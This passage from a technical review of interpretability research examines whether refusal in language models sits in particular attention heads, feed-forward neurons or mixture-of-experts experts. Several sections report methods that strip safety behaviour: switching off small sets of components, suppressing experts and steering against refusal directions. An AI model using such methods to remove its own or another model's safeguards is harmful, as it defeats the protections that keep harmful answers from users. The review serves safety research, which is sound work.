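| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads clearly influence the refusal heads. These effects are far larger than those of Frank's gates, but Chu and colleagues swapped a group of heads rather than one, and measured an internal contribution rather than the likelihood of an answer.

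In all six models, inserting a harmful signal had a larger effect than removing one. If the detection heads' signal simply added to the others, the two effects would be equal. Backup signals would explain the difference. Suppose the refusal heads respond to the sum of two signals, up to a maximum of 1. On a harmful prompt, the detection heads supply 0.6 and other components supply 0.8, so the response is 1. Removing the detection signal lowers it to 0.8, a loss of 20%. On a neutral prompt, both signals are zero, and inserting the detection signal raises the response to 0.6, or 60% of the normal difference between harmful and neutral prompts. Qwen3-4B's figures are close to these, but other kinds of interaction could also produce them.

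Llama-3-8B is the exception, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses the refusal heads. In another of their experiments, doubling the output of the model's detection heads raised the share of safe responses to one set of adversarial prompts from 72% to 97%. This supports their suggestion, because the detection heads can evidently affect the model's answers even though swapping their normal output hardly changes what the refusal heads do. However, doubling may push the detection heads outside their usual range.

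The heads are only partly selective for harmful prompts. In Llama-2, the detection heads' signal was 0.065 on harmful prompts and 0.017 on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction, were also active on plainly neutral prompts, with a signal of 0.148 compared with 0.235 on harmful ones.

### Where safety training leaves its mark

In weight-transplant experiments, feed-forward blocks affected refusal more than attention did. *Localizing Safety Alignment* uses two pairs of models, one with a Qwen-family architecture and seven billion weights, and the other based on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of its tests used sets of up to 30 prompts. A follow-up on the Qwen pair used 100 harmful prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. Copying all the safety-trained model's feed-forward weights into the partner made it refuse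 61 of the prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse eight.

The feed-forward blocks in this architecture hold about seven times as many weights as the attention modules, so a large difference is not surprising in itself. The two figures add up to only 69, which suggests that many refusals need changes in both places. The feed-forward weights also made the partner refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with two for the attention weights.

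The study then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. The block from layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) was the first choice in all six searches, which covered both pairs of models and three sets of harmful prompts, but the margins were tiny. In four searches, the block led by a single prompt out of 30. In the other two, it tied with other blocks on refusals and ranked first on a secondary measure; in one of these, no block produced any refusals. On the larger set of 100 prompts, it produced 13 refusals, and the block from layers 20 to 23 produced 11. In the Llama pair, it never produced more than two refusals out of 30 prompts.

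Layers 8 to 11 may therefore be the best single place to start, but they hold only a small part of what the models learned. Copying both attention and feed-forward weights from the second half of the Qwen model, which excludes layers 8 to 11, produced 44 refusals, while copying them from the first half produced 24. In the Llama pair, the first half did better on two of the three sets of prompts and tied on the third.

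The blocks' effects also depend on one another. As the search added feed-forward blocks to the Qwen model one at a time, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. Testing a block by itself therefore can't establish its importance, since the same weights can help in one combination and hurt in another.

These results do not rule out an important role for attention heads, since a transplant can't reveal the role of a head that safety training left unchanged. Zhou and colleagues ran something close to the reverse experiment by putting the attention weights from before chat training into the chat version of Llama-2. The model remained nearly as safe as the unmodified chat version. Together, the two studies suggest that much of what safety training adds is in the feed-forward blocks, while heads can use abilities they already had to supply information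 that refusal relies on. This may not hold for all models, since Liu, Li and Wu found that chat training changed the attention modules most in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Learning which components to switch off

Most searches score components one at a time, which is a problem if their effects depend on one another. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, instead let an optimiser choose the whole set at once. Each component $u$ has an adjustable number $z_u$, which determines a switch:

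$$m_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \text{switch} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model runs with each component fully on or fully off. An on/off step has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the smooth value $m_u$ instead. The optimiser learns two sets of switches together. One should leave a capable model that no longer refuses, and the other should leave a circuit that still refuses. Penalties keep the circuit small and discourage overlap between the two.

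In Llama-3.1-8B, the first set contained 3.03% of the heads (about 31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of the feed-forward neurons. Yu and colleagues count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron. When they switched this set off, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. They then repeated the search with only heads or only neurons.

| Available to the search | Heads off | Neurons off | Unsafe answers, same dataset | Unsafe answers, new dataset | Knowledge test |
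|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | none | none | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | none | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Neurons only | none | 0.32% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

When restricted to heads, the search switched off nearly three times as many heads as the mixed search, damaged the model's knowledge more, and had a clearly weaker effect on safety. A search restricted to neurons needed fewer than half as many neurons as the mixed search and did as well or better. The heads in the mixed circuit may therefore have been unnecessary. The optimiser may have switched them off only because its objective barely penalised doing so.

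Yu and colleagues also report that the small circuit is enough to produce refusals on its own. With only 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons left on, the model gave no unsafe answers. But the judge checks only for harmful content, so it would also pass a model that produced nonsense or gave the same stock refusal to everything. This circuit also differs from the set of components whose removal stopped refusals, since it contains about three heads and that set contained about 31. A single "safety circuit" would have to be one set of components that produces refusals on its own and whose removal stops them.

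### Why removing heads can do so little

In contrast to these positive results, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that removing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, out of 39 to 50 per model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found no single component that cleanly controlled refusal in smaller models.

Distinguishing between removing a head's output and distorting it resolves part of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues' large dataset-wide effects came from flattening heads, whereas shrinking heads had almost no effect in the same kind of test. When a head's output is missing, later components may still receive enough evidence of harm from elsewhere. A flattened head still writes to the stream, and its output may interfere with the components that read it. Flattening may also put the model in a state that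 no real prompt would produce, a risk that Liu and Chen's planted pathways illustrated. Flattening therefore shows that a particular head can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal needs that head.

Backup heads would explain several other findings. Altering Phi's gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place, but altering ten heads across several layers left only eight. In Llama-2, shrinking three heads for each request did much more than shrinking one. The head that became stronger when Frank removed the gate may be a backup, and so may the signals that seem to limit the effect of Chu and colleagues' swaps. But we can't always tell from a removal's success or failure whether a model has backups. If the selector ranked the wrong heads first, removing them would do nothing even in a model with no backups. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads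 by how strongly they write along the refusal direction and reports that removing a small subset weakens safety.

Feed-forward blocks can also act as backups, not just attention heads. Frank found that these blocks supplied about 23% of the direct signal in Qwen3-8B on varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. When Frank swapped activity between sensitive and control prompts, the most important feed-forward blocks had several times the gate's effect on an internal measure. The comparison is uneven because one block contains thousands of neurons, but a model without its gate still has a large alternative source of the signal. *SafeSeek*'s searches also support this, since neurons alone were enough to account for nearly the whole effect on safety.

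The studies also measure different things. Chu and colleagues' swaps measure the output of refusal heads, while Frank's swaps measure the probability of a fixed answer. The removal experiments in *When Thinking Backfires* use a probe, a simple classifier that detects refusal from the model's internal activity. Any of these measurements can change while the model's answer stays the same. For example, removing a head can weaken a refusal signal but leave it strong enough for the model to refuse. Such a head would look important in an internal test but irrelevant in a count of refusals. Frank found both outcomes for the same head in Phi.

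A decisive experiment would apply removal, flattening and swapping to the same heads in the same model, repeat each test with the likely backups and feed-forward blocks disabled, and compare both the full answers and the internal signals. The result might also depend on how developers trained the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes training that spreads safety over more heads, much as Xie, Shi and colleagues spread refusal over more neurons. If such training works, the concentration of refusal in a few heads is partly a product of the training method and not a fixed property of transformers.

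## Do mixture-of-experts models send harmful requests to a few safety experts?

An ordinary transformer runs every attention head and feed-forward neuron on every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to only a few of the experts in a layer. Some experts could therefore run only on harmful requests, and a researcher might find them just by recording which experts the router selects.

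### How a router chooses

For each token, the router scores the experts in a layer and converts the scores into probabilities. If $h$ is the token's vector, the probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(R h)$$

$R$ has one row of weights per expert, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Mixtral keeps the two highest of its eight probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Newer designs use many smaller experts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picks four of 32, the open model OLMoE picks eight of 64, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight of 128.

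Because the choice is all or nothing, a tiny change in scores can look like a large change in routing. Suppose three of Mixtral's experts, A, B and C, score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 on one prompt, and the other five score 0. The router picks A and B. If another prompt raises C's score to 1.95, the router picks A and C instead. B's selection count would fall from one to zero, even though its probability across all eight experts would fall only from 27% to 26%.

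Researchers usually disable an expert by stopping the router from choosing it. The router then picks the expert with the next-highest score, so the experiment replaces one expert's work with another's. If the substitute can do the same job, the effect will be small even when the original expert normally does it.

### The case for safety experts

*SAFEx* (2025) argues that safety in mixture-of-experts models relies on a few experts with distinct roles. It compares the experts that the router picks most often for plain harmful requests with those it picks most often for the same requests rewritten to get past the model's safeguards. It claims that experts picked often for both kinds of request detect harmful content, and that those picked often only for the plain requests, which the models mostly refuse, control the refusal. It repeats each ranking on several samples of prompts and keeps only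 the experts that rank among the top every time.

Disabling the supposed control experts lowered refusals by about 20 percentage points in all four models.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

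These sets contain less than 1% of the experts in each model. Disabling them left about three quarters of the original refusals in every model, so most refusals don't need these experts. *SAFEx* doesn't report the effect of disabling the same number of random experts. The closest test to a control selected 15 experts in Qwen3 without the repeated sampling, and disabling those lowered refusals by only 7 points. This suggests that the choice of experts matters, although it is only one alternative set in one model.

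The two roles, detection and control, are less certain than the effect. Neither definition uses harmless prompts, and *SAFEx* finds that the router routes harmless prompts much like plain harmful ones. A "control" expert could therefore be one that the router tends to select for any plainly worded prompt. Classifiers trained on the outputs of the supposed detection experts did separate harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on random experts from nearby positions. But information about harm is easy to find in language models, as Wei and colleagues showed for more than half of Llama-2's attention heads, so an expert whose outputs contain it is not necessarily a dedicated detector.

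Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. They compare how often the router picks each expert on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours, such as safe and unsafe answers, and then force or block the experts whose rates differ most. Across six models, steering towards safe behaviour raised safety by up to 20%, and steering away from it lowered safety by 41%. Raising and lowering safety is better evidence than only reducing refusals, because general damage to a model would not make it safer.

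The gain in safety may not carry over to harder prompts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to OLMoE and Qwen3 in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. On harmful requests rewritten to evade refusal, the share of harmless answers rose by at most four percentage points.

### How widely Mixtral spreads its routing

In a May 2026 study, Siddiky compared how concentrated Mixtral's routing is for ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. Counting each expert in each layer separately gives 256 layer–expert pairs. If the router used all pairs equally, it would take 205 of them to cover 80% of its choices. It took 151 on a typical harmless prompt and 154 on a typical harmful one, so harmful prompts don't concentrate the routing on a few experts.

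Siddiky also scored each pair by the gradient of the router's weights, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to the router's treatment of that expert. These scores were much more concentrated, with just 52 pairs on harmless prompts and 58 on harmful ones covering 80% of the total. But when Siddiky averaged the scores over ten prompts before ranking them, the numbers rose to 94 and 92. Averaging would barely have changed the numbers if the same pairs were important on every prompt, so the important pairs must vary.

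Most pairs also behaved similarly on harmful and harmless prompts. Selection frequency differed by less than Siddiky's threshold for 216 of the 256 pairs, and gradient did for 245. The gradient figure is high partly because the threshold was 0.0001 for every layer. In Mixtral's first layer, the most important expert's gradient averaged about 0.00005, so no expert there could have counted as different. Comparing the top ten pairs avoids this problem. Harmful and harmless prompts shared eight of their top ten pairs by gradient, nearly all in the last few layers, and three by frequency. The model is therefore most sensitive to mostly the same experts for both kinds of prompt.

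### How strong is the evidence from suppression?

To test whether a few experts affect refusal, Siddiky then suppressed the five pairs that harmless prompts favoured most and compared answers to 100 harmful prompts with and without the suppression. Siddiky ran the test once with pairs chosen by frequency and once with pairs chosen by gradient.

| Outcome | Chosen by frequency | Chosen by gradient |
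|---|---|---|
| Refusals without suppression | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals with suppression | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from refusal to compliance | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from compliance to refusal | 8 | 3 |

The net falls of 10 and 12 hide changes in both directions. If suppression had no real effect, each changed answer would be as likely to have moved one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $n$ changed answers, of which $k$ moved in the less common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

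$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For the pairs chosen by frequency, $n$ is 26 and $k$ is 8, which gives 2 × 2,533,987 / 67,108,864, or about 0.08. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would arise by chance about one time in 13. For the pairs chosen by gradient, $n$ is 18 and $k$ is 3, which gives 2 × 988 / 262,144, or about 0.008. Doubling this to account for running two tests gives 0.015, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gradient result.

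The unaltered model, with no experts suppressed, refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the first effect. If this is random variation, it should produce changes in both directions, which the calculation already allows for. But the calculation can't rule out a systematic difference between runs, such as a change in settings or in how strictly someone labelled the answers.

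Siddiky also didn't suppress random experts for comparison. Losing any five experts might make Mixtral slightly more compliant, which is more plausible because the suppressed experts favour harmless prompts. A dedicated safety expert should be more active on harmful prompts, so suppressing experts with the opposite preference should have left refusals unchanged.

### A test with matched controls

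In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) fixed most of these problems in October. They ranked the experts in five models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and counted refusals on 100 other harmful prompts. This time they suppressed the experts that scored higher on harmful prompts. They compared experts chosen by gradient with those chosen by frequency and with ten random sets.

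Some experts process far more tokens than others, so Siddiky and colleagues ran a second comparison that matched sets by their approximate share of the routing on harmful prompts, from 1% to 5%, instead of by number of experts. Each comparison had 25 conditions, with five budgets for each of five models. In both comparisons, the experts chosen by gradient reduced refusals more than those chosen by frequency in 24 conditions, and more than the random average in all 25. The largest reductions were as follows.

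| Model | Experts suppressed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 of 256 | 58 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 |

The gradient tended to select experts in later layers, where suppression might simply be more effective. To test this, Siddiky and colleagues chose new sets by frequency, with the same number of experts in each layer as the gradient sets. The gradient sets still did better in 23 conditions and tied in two. In DeepSeek-MoE, 78 refusals remained with the layer-matched set, compared with 59 with the gradient set. In OLMoE, the layer-matched set raised refusals from 34 to 44, while the gradient set cut them to nine. None of the answers were incoherent, and none of the models started refusing harmless prompts.

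This is the best evidence that particular experts have a disproportionate effect on refusal. It also counts against the usual way of finding them, since the experts the router picks more often for harmful prompts were frequently no better than random ones. But the 25 conditions are not independent, because each model's larger sets contain its smaller ones. If each model counts only once, the gradient sets came out ahead in all five, which has a two-sided probability of 0.06 under the coin-toss assumption. Siddiky and colleagues compared the gradient sets with the average of the random sets, which is easier to beat than the best of the ten.

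Outside OLMoE, the effects were moderate. The other four models kept between 72% and 87% of their refusals, even when the most effective number of experts was suppressed. Suppressing more experts didn't always reduce refusals further. In Mixtral, the effect peaked at five experts and then declined, which would be odd if the ranking listed safety experts in order of importance.

It's also unclear why the gradient works. Siddiky and colleagues calculated it from how well the model predicts the prompt's text, without using any refusals. An expert scores high if the router's treatment of it affects the model's predictions of harmful text more than those of harmless text. Such an expert might help the model understand the request, and losing it might make the harm harder to recognise.

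### What a single expert can contribute

Suppressing an expert shows what happens without it, but not how much of the refusal signal passes through it. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) measured this more directly in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Following Arditi and colleagues, they computed a refusal direction from the whole output of a layer in GPT-OSS, Mixtral and OLMoE. They then computed similar directions from individual experts' outputs, and compared how many harmful answers the models gave when steered away from refusal with each direction.

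The whole-layer direction led to harmful answers for 66–94% of requests, depending on the model and system prompt. A single expert's direction achieved 78% of that effect on average when the search could choose the expert's layer and the token position used to compute the direction. The figure fell to 54% when Marbut and colleagues restricted the search to the layer and token position that worked best for the whole-layer direction. Combining all the experts that the router selected in a layer achieved 78% with the unrestricted search and 61% with the restricted one.

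The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the means for each model across three system prompts.

| Model | One expert, free | One expert, fixed | Selected experts, free | Selected experts, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75% | 46% | 69% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 20% | 83% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 89% | 97% | 84% | 78% |

The percentages also overstate the experts' effect, because they compare total rates of harmful answers, including answers the unsteered model would have given anyway. Without a system prompt, OLMoE already gave harmful answers to 64% of requests, and the whole-layer direction raised this to 90%, so an intervention that did nothing would score 71% (64/90). A single expert recovers about 73% of the increase with a free location and 45% with a fixed one. In Mixtral, the fixed expert recovers none of the increase.

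A model can refuse less often without fully answering more harmful requests. Steering Mixtral with the fixed expert cut its refusals from 80% to 48%, but full answers to harmful requests stayed at about 20%. The rest of the responses became incoherent or evasive. *SAFEx* reports only refusal rates for its disabled experts, so some of the 20-point drops it found could also come from incoherent or evasive responses.

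Despite the 78% result, Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is unevenly distributed rather than located in one expert, and several of their results support this. The best layer for steering with the whole output was usually not the best layer for steering with one expert, so the signal appears in more than one place. The best expert also changed with the system prompt. The free search chose eight different experts across the nine combinations of model and prompt. A free search also has more candidates to choose from, so its best result will tend to be higher even if no expert is special.

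Their method also doesn't show whether an expert normally contributes to refusals. To get an output from every expert on every prompt, they forced the tokens through each expert in turn, including experts that the router would never have picked. All the experts in a layer receive the same vector, which may already contain a refusal signal from earlier layers. An expert could therefore produce a good refusal direction just by passing on that signal.

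Safety instructions moved more of the refusal signal outside the experts. At fixed locations, expert-level steering recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt, but only 46% with a prompt that told the model to avoid harmful answers. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusals learned in training while attention carries instructions from the prompt, but they didn't isolate the attention modules to test this. The pattern resembles Arditi and colleagues' finding that ablating the refusal direction in Llama-2 had little effect when a safety prompt was present.

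### Do routing statistics find the right experts?

Marbut and colleagues also looked for safety experts in the usual way, by comparing how often the router ranked each expert first on harmful and harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, this frequency differed little for most experts but stood out for a few, much as the safety-expert account predicts. If those few produced refusals, they should have yielded better steering directions than other experts.

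Directions from the experts that stood out in routing statistics produced harmful answers clearly more often than directions from randomly chosen experts only in GPT-OSS, where they did so in an average of 19–32% of test cases, depending on the system prompt, compared with 10–13%. In OLMoE, the two groups never differed by more than six points, and no difference was statistically significant. In Mixtral, they were almost equal without a system prompt, and random experts did better with one, by 21% to 4% and by 13% to 6%. Both groups had passed an initial screening for their effect on refusal words, so the comparison was demanding, but it tested what routing statistics add to that screening.

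Counting only the first choice also exaggerates how concentrated the routing is. GPT-OSS uses four experts per token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The four receive 15% of the router's total probability, only slightly more than the 12.5% they would receive if all 32 experts were weighted equally. A small shift in scores can therefore change which expert comes first while barely changing the layer's output, as in the example with experts A, B and C.

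When Marbut and colleagues counted all four experts, the entropy of the routing differences rose by 38%, meaning that the differences were spread over more experts. It rose by a similar amount in OLMoE, where each token uses eight experts. Much of the apparent concentration therefore came from ignoring most of the experts the model used.

This may not apply to every model or task. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the top-weighted expert's output closely approximated the prediction of the full set of experts. In a model like that, counting only the top-weighted expert would lose less information.

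### Topic or harmful intent?

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject matter as well as intent. A router might send questions about explosives to experts in chemistry, whether the questions come from a terrorist or a student. Researchers who compared harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones would then mislabel the chemistry experts as safety experts.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, separated the two by rewriting harmful requests with a harmless aim and as few other changes as possible. For example, a request for instructions on how to "destroy" a family's happiness became a request for instructions on how to "create" it. They measured the difference in routing with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average:

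$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over tokens and layers, and made several other comparisons to help interpret its size.

| Requests compared | Routing divergence |
|---|---|
| Coding request, with and without text that induces a refusal | 0.01 |
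| Translation request, with and without text that induces a refusal | 0.03 |
| Harmful request and its harmless rewrite | 0.10 |
| Two random harmless rewrites | 0.23 |
| Two random harmful requests | 0.24 |
| Coding and translation | 0.41 |
| Coding and harmful requests | 0.52 |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.71 |

Changing the intent altered the routing less than half as much as swapping one harmful request for another. Coding requests differed from harmful requests only slightly more than from translation requests, which are equally harmless. The largest divergence may be partly due to the translation requests coming from a Cherokee–English dataset, since text in an uncommon language could be routed unusually.

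However, the matched pairs share most of their wording as well as their topic, and a router tends to send the same words to the same experts. The low divergence of 0.10 could therefore reflect shared words more than shared subject matter. Jiang and colleagues thought that syntax influenced Mixtral's router more than topic did. In three models, Zhang and colleagues also compared the routing of a refusal with that of a compliant answer to the same harmful request, and compared the routing of refusals of different requests. Refusals tend to use similar stock phrases, so if routing depended only on wording, they should be routed alike. But routing was more similar between the refusal and the compliant answer to the same request. In GPT-OSS, these shared an average of 7.9 of their top eight experts per layer, compared with 5.3 for refusals of different requests. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3,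 where the averages were 7.2 and 6.7.

The router thus seems to respond mainly to the content of the request, and a model can switch from refusing to complying while using almost the same experts. But intent may still have some influence, as 0.10 is not zero. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't rule out experts associated with particular behaviours. An expert that runs on both harmful and harmless requests could also affect refusal, because its output depends on the vector it receives, but routing statistics would not reveal this.

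### Many small experts or a few large ones

Marbut and colleagues found no clear safety experts in Mixtral. They think this is because a layer with eight large experts has less room for specialists than one with 128 small ones. Each Mixtral expert is about 28 times as large as one of OLMoE's and may need to handle a wide range of text. Without a system prompt, the routing differences were less concentrated in Mixtral (entropy 3.17) than in OLMoE (1.66) or GPT-OSS (1.42). But when the researchers counted every selected expert, OLMoE's entropy rose to 2.80, much closer to Mixtral's 3.15. Only GPT-OSS remained clearly more concentrated, at 2.20.

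Siddiky and colleagues' measurements suggest that models with more experts use them less evenly. For each prompt and layer, they calculated an effective number of experts, which equals the total number of experts if the router uses them all equally and 1 if it uses only one.

| Model | Experts per layer | Effective share, harmless prompts | Effective share, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 90% | 89% |
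| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 75% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 61% | 59% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 35% | 34% |

The number of routing choices per expert explains some of this trend. For a 20-token prompt, Mixtral's router makes 40 choices per layer, or five per expert on average. Qwen3's router makes 160, or 1.25 per expert, so some experts would go unused even if the choices were random. The columns for harmful and harmless prompts are also nearly identical, so although smaller experts may be more specialised in general, there is little sign that they specialise more in harmful requests.

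The number of experts also doesn't predict how much suppression reduces refusals. Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-MoE and OLMoE all have between 60 and 64 experts per layer, but their largest reductions in refusals were 13%, 28% and 74%. Siddiky and colleagues found that the effect tended to be larger in models whose routing was more concentrated for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The correlation was strong (0.90), but with only five models it could easily be due to chance ($p$ = 0.08). OLMoE also refused least often before suppression, only 34 times out of 100, and weakly learned refusals may be easier to disrupt.

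### When safety training changes the routing

Training can make a mixture-of-experts model safer by teaching its experts to produce refusals or by teaching its router to send harmful requests to experts that already do. To distinguish the two, Liang and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse harmful requests that had bypassed its safeguards. They then recorded the original model's routing on such requests and forced the trained model to use that routing while processing them.

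Before training, the share of harmless answers ranged from 10% to 47% across three kinds of rewritten request. Training raised it to 99–100%, but restoring the old routing lowered it to 54–61%, so much of the improvement depended on where the router sent the requests. The old routing may also have caused problems because the trained experts had adapted to different inputs. But the share stayed above its level before training, which shows that the experts had changed as well.

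This helps explain why protecting the routing might protect a model's safety. *SafeMoE* penalises changes in the routing of harmful requests while a developer trains a model for another task. It reduced OLMoE's harmfulness score after harmful training from 62 to 5. The paper describes the method as keeping harmful inputs routed to "safety-critical experts", but the result would be the same if safety depended on the usual combination of many experts.

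Liang and colleagues also built a training method that alternates between two steps. One step changes only selected experts and keeps the routing fixed. The other changes only the router, so that rewritten requests follow much the same routes as the original ones. They selected experts that the router used more for rewritten requests that got harmful answers than for the original requests, which the model refused. They call these experts safety-critical. *SAFEx* uses the same term for its own experts but applies almost the opposite criterion, since its control experts are used often when the model refuses.

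After this training, OLMoE gave harmless answers to every request in the test. Restoring the selected experts, 10–15% of those in each layer, to their original weights lowered the share of harmless answers to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. This difference is less informative than it looks because, apart from the router, training had changed only the selected experts, so most experts in a random set already had their original weights. Copying just the trained experts into the original model is a more useful test. It raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%, so changing a minority of experts was enough to teach most of the new behaviour. That doesn't mean the original model's safe behaviour was located in those experts, since training can often produce a new behaviour in whichever weights it is allowed to change.

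The location of the selected experts also conflicts with other results. In Liang and colleagues' detailed count for OLMoE, 86–96% of the selections were in the first four of its 16 layers, and none were beyond the sixth. Siddiky and colleagues' gradient sets were concentrated in later layers, averaging about two thirds of the way through the five models. Both methods selected experts that can change how a model responds to harmful requests, but one selected experts that react when safeguards fail, and the other selected experts whose routing affects the prediction of harmful text.

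In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues argue that concentrating safety behaviour in a few experts makes a model vulnerable to any input that avoids them, and propose training that spreads the behaviour across more experts. A model can have this vulnerability without a dedicated group of safety experts. In Liang and colleagues' fully trained OLMoE, differences in how well experts had learned to refuse were enough to create it.

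## Are recognising harm, refusing and complying handled by the same components?

A model that gives a harmful answer may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these cases, yet most searches for refusal directions, neurons, heads and experts relied on such counts or on the first words of the answer. Two studies can therefore disagree about where safety is located because one found components that recognise harm and the other found components that produce refusals.

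Complying also requires more than not refusing, because a model that doesn't refuse a request for malware still has to write the code. Several groups have tried to separate these behaviours by disrupting one and checking whether the others still work.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt. The second token follows a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Models refuse less reliably when those formatting tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms partly at those tokens.

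Comparing harmful instructions that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers can't show whether the vectors reflect harm or refusal, because the two groups differ in both. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes, collecting harmful instructions that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the vectors for these instructions resembled those for refused harmful instructions or those for answered harmless ones.

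| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, answered | closer to harmful, refused | closer to harmless, answered |
| Harmless instruction, refused | closer to harmless, answered | closer to harmful, refused |

At the end of the instruction, the vectors group by whether the request is harmful, but a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. So in at least some of the cases where the model wrongly refuses or complies, it still represents the harmfulness of the request correctly.

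Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, both measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, this direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. The low similarity is weaker evidence of separate representations than it seems, because the two directions come from different tokens, and a model might represent the same information differently at each.

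Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by computing two directions at the same token, one for refusal and one for moral disapproval. Their similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, unrelated directions at that token exceed this similarity more than one time in twenty. However, moral disapproval is broader than recognising a harmful request, and the Qwen result was sensitive to how Reblitz-Richardson scaled the data.

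### A question that reverses the answers

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, so recognising harm called for an agreeable word instead of a refusal.

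| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction can't simply be promoting refusal words, because adding it here leads to "Certainly", whereas adding it to an ordinary request leads to a refusal. This would be expected if the direction caused later layers to process the request as more harmful and then produce whichever response the prompt called for.

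The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model still judged the request harmless. But "No" is close to a refusal, so the direction might make that answer more likely whatever the model's judgement. For the bomb, adding the direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Interpreted the same way, this would mean that the refusal direction made the bomb request seem harmless, which would be strange. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level by directly producing words that express refusal. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it can't establish that the refusal direction leaves recognition of harm unchanged.

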